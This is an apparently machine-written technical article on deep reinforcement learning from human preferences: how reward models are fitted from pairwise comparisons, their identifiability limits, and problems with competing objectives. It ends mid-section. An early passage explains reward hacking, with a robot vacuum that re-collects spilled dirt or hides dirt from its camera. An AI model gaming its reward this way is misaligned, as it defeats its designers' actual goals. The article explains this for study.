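# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, and its limits with several objectives

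## Reward, comparisons and competing objectives

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences is a method for training an AI system on a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. A person watches pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to assign a number to each step of behavior, and the system trains to get the highest total it can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method on simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their version, DRLHP, uses a single reward model that keeps learning from new comparisons during training. Developers have since applied the idea to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

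People usually want more than one thing from a machine, but the reward model outputs only one number per step. Explaining why and when this might cause problems requires a few terms from reinforcement learning.

### Agent, policy, trajectory, return

In a robot vacuum cleaner, the control program is the agent. At each moment the sensors supply a state (the robot's position, how full the bin is, what the camera shows), and the program chooses an action, such as turning left or switching on the brush. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of states and actions from a run, such as an hour of cleaning. A clip is a short stretch of a trajectory, one or two seconds long in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

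A reward is a number that goes with a step, for instance +1 for each gram of dirt that the robot picks up. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Most formulas make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that picks up one gram, then nothing, then two grams has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The same policy can lead to different trajectories on different days, because dirt and furniture move, so a reinforcement learning algorithm searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest average, or expected, return. Its only information about what the owner wanted comes from the reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards.

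### Why a reward function is hard to write

A cleaning robot that earns one point per gram of dirt collected can also earn points by tipping out its bin and collecting the same dirt again. If the designer instead rewards the robot when no dirt is left in view, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that it may learn to cover the dirt up, because it observes dirt only through its camera. This is usually called reward hacking.

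Their survey lists further difficulties. A reward has to guide the agent as well as define the goal. A robot rewarded only for a spotless apartment may never receive a reward, and so never learn. Some events call for an infinite penalty, such as the death of a patient in a simulated cancer treatment, but standard algorithms cannot handle infinite values, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. When a reward combines several signals, the designer often does not know how to weight them and has to try one setting after another.

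For some tasks it is unclear how to write a reward function. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. If a person can perform the task, inverse reinforcement learning can use demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain them. This is of little help when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike ours, because hardly anyone could control it well enough to demonstrate the task. People can still recognize good behavior in such a robot, which is all they need to do to compare examples of its behavior.

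### Why compare and not score

The labeler, the person who answers the questions, could also watch one clip at a time and score it out of ten, but this requires a scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), which deals with judgments such as image quality and taste, notes that raters need careful training to know which value to assign. Even then, different people use the scale differently, and the same person uses it differently from day to day. Someone who has watched ten clumsy vacuum cleaners will score the eleventh generously. The same person needs no scale to say which of two is less clumsy. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots.

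According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), researchers assume that comparisons are easier. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) supports this assumption with experiments on a variety of tasks, in which a single score was often significantly noisier than a single comparison. But a comparison contains less information than an exact score would, because it shows only which clip is better, not by how much. Comparisons are therefore better only if their noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail.

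A recent user study suggests otherwise. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated clips of simulated robots and generally did not find it difficult, according to a standard workload questionnaire. But the sample was small, and people can find rating easy without doing it consistently. The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The paper takes this as a sign of real preferences that the built-in reward misses, but the participants' use of the scale could equally have drifted, and the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right. Comparisons have errors too. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts who judged pairs of clips got 12.8% of them wrong. The argument for comparisons is good when a task has no natural scale, but weaker as a general claim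 about people.

Labelers judge clips rather than single actions because one twitch of one joint is hard to call good or bad. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that a labeler who sees a stretch of behavior can judge its outcome.

### Work before 2017, and what deep networks changed

Researchers had been training agents on human judgments for years before DRLHP, on small problems. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A linear model learns to predict these ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic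 methods reached hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. Soon afterwards, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) tested comparisons on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. In *APRIL* (2012), by the same three researchers, the expert compared each new full-length trajectory with the best one so far. About 15 such answers were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning on two toy problems, a car that must rock its way up a hill and the simulated cancer treatment. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) used pairs of short clips that began in the same state, on four small benchmarks.

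All of these methods relied on a short list of features (measured properties of the behavior), so the learner had only a few numbers to find. Most combined the features using simple weights. Christiano and colleagues describe these features as hand-coded, which fits Wilson and colleagues' work better than *APRIL*. In *APRIL*, a clustering algorithm formed the features from the robot's own sensor and motor data, and a trajectory's score was a weighted sum of the fractions of time it spent in each cluster.

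Because a deep network learns its own features from raw observations, DRLHP could handle Atari screens and simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn a game, which is too long for a person to give feedback throughout by pressing keys. Once a reward model has learned to predict the labeler's choices, it can score every step in the labeler's place, and in DRLHP people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. But Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, though this took less than ten times as much human time because they used short clips instead of whole trajectories. The slides of a talk on the subject, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, still describe the 500 or more answers that deep methods require as unrealistic.

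Another drawback of a deep reward model is that it has no list of weights for named features, which matters more when goals compete. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few such features, anyone can see from the learned weights how much one feature is worth relative to another.

### Two objectives, three policies

Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor and also wants nothing broken. Instead of one reward per step we can write down two, one for cleaning and one for care. This list is a reward vector, and adding it up along a trajectory gives a return for each objective. Here are three policies with made-up returns, higher being better in both columns:

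| Policy | Cleaning | Care | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Careful | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Erratic | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Careful does better than Erratic on both objectives, so nobody who wants both should choose Erratic. The returns alone don't determine whether Hurried or Careful is better, because each does better on one objective. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Hurried and Careful are Pareto-optimal, but Erratic is not, even though it does better than Hurried on care. The set of all Pareto-optimal policies is the Pareto front.

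To pick one policy from the front, someone has to say how much each objective counts. Scalarization turns the vector into one number, usually by a weighted sum in which the weights are positive and add up to 1. The last two columns of the table do this. With equal weights Careful wins, and with 0.8 on cleaning Hurried wins. The changeover comes at a weight of 0.625 on cleaning, where both score 6.375. No choice of positive weights makes Erratic the winner. (Weighted sums cannot express every preference a person might have, but they are where most methods start.)

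Many designers choose the weights by hand. They set some rewards and penalties, train the agent, look at the result and adjust. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that the designer sees only the few policies these attempts produce, so an acceptable one may be far from the best available. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for electricity in a power system need not double the output. Hayes and colleagues also object that an engineer who sets the weights is settling a trade-off that may be for a government or a patient to decide.

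They also give the example of a household robot that smashes a vase. With a single reward, the owner can learn from the agent's estimates only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner might then decide that the estimate for the dog is wrong, or that it is right but saving the vase was worth the risk. These are different mistakes that need different fixes, and they cannot be told apart from the single number.

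A comparison loses the same information at an earlier stage. When a labeler prefers the clip with the cleaner floor and the toppled vase, the answer records the choice but not the considerations behind it or how much each one counted. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that modeling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function."

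### One labeler with several goals, or several labelers who disagree

"Several objectives" can mean two different situations. In one, a single labeler has several goals and weighs them more or less consistently. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) built a small example in which an agent on a grid can use a fire extinguisher or escort six lost people to safety. One expert compares trajectories, always prefers the one that saves more people, and considers time spent on the fire only to break ties. There is a right answer here, so one can check whether the agent learned it.

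When one clip is better on one criterion and worse on another, a labeler may be unable to say which is better overall. Wirth and colleagues note that most methods assume that such pairs don't occur. DRLHP lets the labeler mark a pair as incomparable and then leaves it out of the training data. If labelers use that option mostly when objectives conflict, the training data will contain the fewest examples of the trade-offs the reward model most needs to learn.

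In the other situation, several labelers weigh the goals differently. Suppose two people share the apartment, and one gives cleaning a weight of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.5. According to the table, the first prefers Hurried and the second prefers Careful, and neither is mistaken. A reward model trained on both people's answers will learn a compromise that depends partly on who answered more questions. More comparisons would show each person's preferences more precisely but wouldn't settle whose should prevail. Hayes and colleagues describe a larger case, a reservoir where farmers want water stored for the summer and people on the shore want the level kept low enough to avoid floods. They advise computing a set of good policies and leaving the choice to a local council or government.

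Contradictory answers in a set of comparisons may come from one person's mistakes or from disagreement between two people. The two are easy to confuse because they can produce the same data. On most Atari games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on a program's answers, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues give labeling errors and inconsistency between contractors on the same run as possible reasons for the worse results, but they could not separate the two.

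### Scripted teachers

The program in that comparison is a scripted teacher. It answers comparisons from a reward function that the agent never sees, in the simplest case by always choosing the clip with the higher total reward. Scripted teachers answer at once and cost almost nothing. They also make an experiment repeatable, which is the reason Akrour and colleagues give for using one. Most usefully, they let the researcher measure the trained agent against the same reward function that produced the answers. With several objectives, the researcher can set the weights, hide them from the agent, and check whether its behavior matches them. This check is hardly possible with a human teacher, because the researcher can't observe a person's weights directly.

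Most of the research has relied on simulated users, some of which make mistakes by design. The automated expert of Wilson and colleagues answers partly at random, and errs more often when two clips are hard to tell apart. But people may also care about something other than the return, which such noise doesn't capture. Five volunteers labeled clips for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), with each clip's true return displayed above it as a tiebreaker. For some kinds of pair, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy. The paper illustrates this but doesn't count such pairs, so it doesn't show how common they are.

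Conversely, a scripted teacher can use information that a person cannot see. The standard reward functions for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces in the joints. Torque does not show in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty before running their experiments.

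## How a reward model is fitted from comparisons

DRLHP trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, using three processes that run asynchronously. In the first, the agent acts in its environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. The second cuts pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories and sends them to a labeler. The third fits the reward model to the labeler's answers and passes the updated model to the agent.

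The reward model can be small. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units that takes the observation and action at one step and outputs one number. For Atari, they used an image network that takes the last four screens as input. They blacked out the score on these screens because a model with access to it would have had little to learn from the labeler.

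### From an answer to a training example

A clip lasts 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in the Atari games. Labelers needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain clip length, the time they needed grew in proportion to that length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips in that proportional range, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The two clips usually start in different situations, so labelers were told to ignore how the agent got there and judge only what happens in the clip.

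The labeler can give four answers. The program stores each usable one as a pair of numbers, μ_A and μ_B, which divide the preference between the clips:

| Answer | μ_A | μ_B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 0 |
| B is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can't tell | not stored | not stored |

The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that look about the same and "can't tell" for clips that the labeler doesn't understand or finds hard to evaluate. If one clip shows a cleaner floor and the other an unbroken vase, answering "tie" trains the model to value the two clips equally, while answering "can't tell" has no effect on the model.

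### The formula and the loss

Nobody observes the rewards, only the choices, so the method needs an assumption that links them. It first adds up the predicted rewards of all the steps in a clip, without discounting, which gives a sum R for each clip. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the two sums into a probability that the labeler prefers A:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

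As the second form shows, the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers the labeler actually gave become more probable. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

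loss = −[μ_A ln P(A preferred) + μ_B ln P(B preferred)]

and which the program adds up over the stored comparisons.

Suppose the model predicts rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 for the two steps of clip A, and 0.5 and 0.2 for the two steps of clip B. The sums are 1.2 and 0.7, a difference of 0.5, so the predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62.2%. If the labeler prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.622 = 0.474. If the labeler prefers B, it is −ln 0.378 = 0.974. If the labeler calls it a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.724, which training could lower to 0.693 by making the sums equal.

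This method is still standard. *PrefO2O* (2026), a robotics paper, uses the same sum, formula and loss. For language models, a complete response usually replaces the clip. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers often build the reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that outputs a single number.

### Equal credit for every step

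The reward model is trained by gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss would change if each predicted reward rose slightly, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. A step's reward affects the loss only through the clip's sum, so the gradient with respect to the predicted reward is the same for every step of a clip. It is P(A preferred) − μ_A for each step of A and μ_A − P(A preferred) for each step of B.

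In the example, if the labeler prefers A, the gradient is 0.622 − 1 = −0.378 for both steps of A and +0.378 for both steps of B. Training therefore pushes the 0.8 and the 0.4 up and the 0.5 and the 0.2 down, all with equal strength. The predictions may still change by different amounts because all steps share the network's weights. The labeler's answer doesn't show which moment of the clip led to the preference, and predictions of 1.1 and 0.1 for clip A would have given the same sum and the same loss.

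The effects of different steps in a clip can be separated only by using other comparisons. Suppose that in one clip a robot vacuum cleaner picks up dirt and then topples a vase, and the labeler prefers a clip in which it does neither. Training lowers the reward for picking up dirt as much as the reward for toppling the vase. If the robot also picks up dirt without an accident in hundreds of other clips, and labelers like those, the reward for picking up dirt will recover, leaving most of the penalty on toppling the vase. This requires enough clips in which one event occurs without the other.

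In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between training and use. Most methods fit the model to total scores over clips but then use its scores for single steps, which the data hardly constrain. The same model predicted substantially better when applied to clips. Their method therefore updates the policy on entire clips, giving every action in a clip a weight that grows exponentially with the clip's total score. It beat existing methods on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. This avoids relying on doubtful single-step scores, but good and bad actions within a clip still get the same weight.

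### Guarding against mistakes and memorization

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley-Terry formula gives such mistakes a probability near zero when the difference between the sums is large. DRLHP therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random, with each clip equally likely to be chosen. In the worked example, the chance that the labeler chooses A becomes 0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 61.0%.

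The correction is small here but large when the model strongly favors one clip. With a difference of 5, the plain formula gives A a 99.3% chance of being preferred. If the labeler picks B, the gradient on each step has a size of 0.99 under the plain formula but only 0.11 with the 10% assumption, which in effect treats the answer as a probable mistake. It often will be a mistake, but a labeler who noticed an unusual accident in clip A would also pick B, and that single answer would change the model very little.

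A deep network could memorize a few thousand comparisons without learning anything general, so DRLHP takes several steps to prevent this. It trains an ensemble of three networks, each on its own random sample of the stored comparisons. The samples are drawn with replacement, so a given network gets some comparisons more than once and others not at all. The program then normalizes the three outputs separately and averages them. For each network, it also holds out 1/e of the data, about 37%, as a validation set used only to test predictions. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) discourages memorizing, and the program adjusts its strength to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% higher than the training loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) also added random noise to the input images.

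Averaging also helps in situations that the clips never showed. A single network may output a very high reward there by accident, but several networks are less likely to all make the same error. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner room. Most of the clips came from that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer one. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the one that had trained alongside the model. With a single network, results were erratic and many of the new agents earned almost nothing.

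### Choosing what to ask, and when

The ensemble also helps to choose the comparisons. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and has each network predict the labeler's answer. It then sends the labeler the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. If the three networks give A a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of being preferred, the pair is worth asking about. If they give 62%, 61% and 60%, the answer will probably not change them much.

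Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation and note that it made results worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how much each answer would improve the agent. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method because it was no better than choosing pairs at random and slowed down their updates. Some later work still used it, including *SURF* (2022), which also kept the ensemble of three reward models.

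The comparisons have to be spread over training, because the agent needs a usable reward model early on but will later reach situations that no early clip contained. DRLHP first collects comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, a quarter of the total on the robots and 500 on Atari. It then asks for comparisons less and less often, a schedule known as label annealing. On Atari the rate is roughly proportional to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the number of frames in millions, so it has halved by 5 million frames and fallen to one-eleventh of its starting value by 50 million. With human contractors the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven rates.

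The Atari version also trains on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones have enough influence when the total is large. A run with 5,500 comparisons has therefore discarded almost half of them by the end. If a rare accident appeared only in the early clips, the labeler's judgment of it no longer affects training.

### What the answers leave undetermined

Even a perfect fit does not uniquely determine the rewards. Adding 10 to the predicted reward of every step in the worked example changes the sums to 21.2 and 20.7, but their difference is still 0.5, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. This happens whenever the two clips are equally long, because the constant adds the same amount to both sums.

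The constant is harmless if every run of the task has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. If the agent can end a run early, however, the constant may reverse what it learns. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent on a grid that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward gives the agent +1 for each step it stays away, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards.

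Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes. The standard simulator stops when a robot falls over, but they let the run continue and put a penalty into the hidden reward instead. They explain that an ending reveals something about the task, which would have spoiled a test of learning from comparisons alone. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes have become common practice partly because of the undetermined constant. In their grid experiments, learning from summed rewards failed badly on tasks that could end early unless they added a workaround.

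The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more general version of the formula, which divides the difference between the sums by a noise level β. If labelers prefer A 62.2% of the time, the difference is 0.5 with β = 1 but 1.0 with β = 2. The same answers could come from a careless labeler comparing clips that differ a lot or a careful labeler comparing clips that differ a little. This seems harmless for a single reward, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

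But the assumption about labelers' mistakes also affects the relative sizes of rewards, and therefore the trade-off between objectives. Suppose labelers choose the cleaner floor 62.2% of the time in one kind of pair, and the unbroken vase 90% of the time in another. The plain formula turns these rates into reward differences of 0.50 and 2.20, so the vase counts 4.4 times as much as the dirt. If we assume that 10% of the answers are random, the differences become 0.56 and 2.83, and the vase counts 5.1 times as much.

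In practice the program fixes the constant and the scale. DRLHP shifts the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1 on the robots and 0.05 on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues repeated this every 100,000 steps and found the choice of standard deviation important for stable training, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. *SURF* instead restricts the output at each step to between −1 and 1, so one step can lower a clip's sum by at most 2 relative to any other step, however bad the event it shows.

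### What unlimited data would reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much of a reward function one could recover from unlimited data. A reward is only partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce the same data. They prove that noisy comparisons can identify the reward of every possible step exactly, assuming that the noise has the Bradley-Terry form with a known β and that the labeler compares clips of every length, including a single step against an empty clip. Comparing a step with an empty clip shows whether its reward is positive or negative. DRLHP compares clips of equal length, which can't show this, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on clip length to future work.

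If the labeler compares only complete trajectories, the reward function remains ambiguous in another way. For example, one could add a bonus when the robot enters the kitchen and subtract it when the robot leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. This change, called potential shaping, alters the rewards of individual steps but not which policy is best, so an agent should learn the same behavior from either version.

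Perfect labelers are less informative than noisy ones. A labeler who makes Bradley-Terry errors chooses the worse clip more often when the two clips are close in value, so their difference in value can be estimated from the error rate. Without errors, the labels give only the order. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth -10. The gamble is the better choice if a win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. An errorless labeler who compares single outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, ranking the win above the safe action and the loss below it.

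In principle, a noisy labeler's answers would reveal the difference, but only after a great many comparisons. With β = 1, the labeler would wrongly prefer the safe action to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win's reward is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. If 10% of answers were random, as DRLHP assumes, the resulting errors would obscure the difference between these rates.

Comparing clips that contain several events is a more practical way to learn how large each reward should be. If a labeler accepts one broken cup in return for a spotless room but not for a slightly cleaner rug, the penalty for the cup must lie between the rewards for the rug and the room. This works even if the labeler makes no errors. According to Skalse and colleagues, how much errorless comparisons reveal depends on the environment. In the best case they leave only the scale of the rewards undetermined,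 and in the worst they reveal little more than the order of the individual steps. The usual scripted teacher makes no errors, so experiments that use one rely on clips that happen to show such trade-offs.

### A moving target for the agent

In DRLHP the reward function changes whenever the reward model is updated, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it stays fixed. An action that received a reward of 0.6 early in training may later receive 0.2, and the reward for a behavior can disappear while the agent is still learning it.

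Freezing the reward model early would avoid this problem but create a worse one. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the first clips did not contain, where the model's predictions are little better than guesses. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agents sometimes learned bizarre behavior.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* deals with the changing reward mainly through its choice of learning algorithms. Both are on-policy, so they learn only from fresh trajectories, scored by a recent reward model. On the robots, the paper also adjusts a small bonus for varied actions so that the agent keeps exploring as the reward changes. Off-policy algorithms need fewer steps because they reuse old experience, but the stored rewards may come from outdated models. Ibarz and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm but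 stored no rewards, computing them from the reward model when needed. *PEBBLE* (2021) and the traffic-control paper instead recalculate every stored reward after each update of the reward model.

Because the agent and the reward model are trained together, a well-behaved agent is weak evidence that the reward model is right. McKinney and colleagues showed this with a simulated running robot and a scripted teacher whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Agents with more training ran better. But when the researchers froze the reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch, the order reversed, and the reward models from the longest runs gave the worst results.

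The clips in those long runs mostly showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the model therefore learned little about poor movement, which is all a new agent produces at first. They saw no significant effect of this kind in their small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a person's priorities from a learned reward model. The model may have been good enough to guide one agent along one path without being accurate elsewhere.

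### Methods that skip the reward model

Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each clip by the sum of the log probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions, instead of by predicted rewards. Minimizing the loss makes the actions in preferred clips more likely, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The method assumes that people judge a clip by how close its actions come to the best possible ones, not by the reward collected during the clip. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adopts this method because supervised learning is simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

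*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) trains by trial and error but still without a reward model. Several evaluators compare each pair of clips, and the method inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the difference in reward between the clips from the share who prefer A. If 31 of 50 evaluators prefer A, the share is 0.62 and the estimated difference is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49. A positive difference makes the actions in A more likely and those in B less likely, in proportion to its size. Every action in a clip again receives the same credit.

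SP3O values a clip by the rewards within it plus an estimate of the reward the agent will receive after the last step, on the assumption that people care where the agent is heading. If two robots are equally far from a goal on average, a labeler will probably prefer the one approaching it. Short clips rely heavily on the labeler's guess about the future, while long clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. On three simulated robots at the longest time horizon, at least one of the clip lengths tried let SP3O beat the other methods that don't use a reward model.

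The robot experiments used 50 simulated answers per pair. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50 steps, the setup works out to 900 pairs per update, or 4.5 million answers over 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers per robot task. Without a reward model to stand in for the labeler, SP3O needs new answers throughout training, a limitation that Assmus and colleagues acknowledge. The backward calculation also fails with one answer per pair, because the share is then 0 or 1 and the estimated difference is infinite. In their language-model experiment, Assmus and colleagues used only +1 or −1, which discards the size of the preference.

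Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, drop the logistic formula. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and asks evaluators to compare batches of trajectories from before and after. It keeps the direction of the change if the majority prefers the new batch and reverses it otherwise. They prove that under certain conditions this converges to a policy that small changes no longer improve. The proof requires only that the better batch becomes more likely to be preferred as the difference in value grows, so there is no need to know how often people err at a given difference. It still assumes that all the answers depend on a single true value for each trajectory.

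## Theory: what one learned score can and cannot express

The methods described so far assume that one number captures how good a trajectory is. A labeler with several goals can still satisfy this assumption. The owner who gives cleaning a weight of 0.8 and care a weight of 0.2 in effect has a single reward, the weighted sum of the two. If the owner answers every comparison according to that sum, a reward model can learn it without treating the two goals separately.

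### The case for a single score

The general argument goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out in 1947 when a person's choices under uncertainty amount to maximizing an average. Their theory covers preferences between lotteries, such as a 90% chance of a spotless floor with a 10% chance of a broken vase. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
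- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

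*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applied the theorem to reinforcement learning. The hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. The paper treats the agent's entire history as the outcome and defines the reward for a step as the resulting change in utility. If the history's utility was 3 before the step and 5 after it, the reward is 2. The four axioms are enough to define such a reward, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

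Most algorithms use a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists exactly when a fifth axiom holds along with the other four. The fifth axiom is roughly that putting the same step in front of two histories can change the difference in their values only by shrinking it by a discount factor for that step.

Some ordinary goals break the axioms. Suppose the owner wants the cleanest floor possible with at most 0.1 breakages per run on average. Plan A scores 6 on cleaning and breaks nothing, while plan B scores 9 but averages 0.2 breakages, so the owner prefers A. If each plan is mixed half and half with plan C, which scores 5 and breaks nothing, the mixture with A scores 5.5 and the mixture with B scores 7 with exactly 0.1 breakages. The owner now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues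 give a similar example and conclude that such constraints don't always fit their definition of a goal. One could equally conclude that the definition is too narrow, since limits on average harm are common in safety rules.

In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify a single reward, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in practice. People's preferences drift during labeling and depend on how the question is framed. When the options are complex, people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert also objects that preferences have many dimensions, but this alone doesn't violate the theorem's four axioms, because someone with ten goals and a fixed trade-off between them satisfies all four.

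A related dispute concerns how general a single reward is. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and they treated multi-objective learning as a specialized problem whose solutions usually don't generalize. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley joined the debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Critics reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors can handle it too, whereas turning a vector into one number discards information.

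Any fixed rule for combining objectives produces a single objective, so it matters little whether single-objective or multi-objective learning is more general. A reader made this point in a comment on a post by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, who argue for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The reader added that people can inspect a vector of scores and change how it is combined while the agent is running, neither of which a single number allows, however complicated the rule behind it.

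### New weights need new labels

Suppose the owner labels clips with weights of 0.8 on cleaning and 0.2 on care, then inherits a porcelain collection and wants equal weights. The new scores can't be calculated from the learned ones, because a learned score of 7.6 could come from returns of 9 on cleaning and 2 on care, as with the Hurried policy, or from 7 on cleaning and 10 on care. With equal weights, the first pair scores 5.5 and the second 8.5.

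The old answers don't help much, because each records only which clip was preferred under the old weights. Those where the preferred clip was better on both goals would still be valid, but the data don't show which these are. A deep reward model has no separate weight on breakages to raise, so the owner has to label comparisons again.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing ways to address this limit. In some methods, labelers give feedback on each objective separately. In others, they judge according to a stated weighting of the objectives. Both require someone to list the objectives in advance.

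Separate rewards also bring back the problem of scale. Comparisons don't determine a reward's scale, so two separately learned rewards have arbitrary units, and a weight of 0.5 on each has no fixed meaning. Smith and colleagues list calibrating these scales as an open problem for multi-objective learning. A labeler who judges which behavior is better overall avoids the problem by comparing the goals directly. This is an advantage of the single score as long as the trade-off stays the same.

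### Balanced policies that no weighting selects

A fixed trade-off can itself be something that a weighted sum cannot express. Suppose a robot has two rooms to clean and loses time whenever it moves between them. Its daily returns might be:

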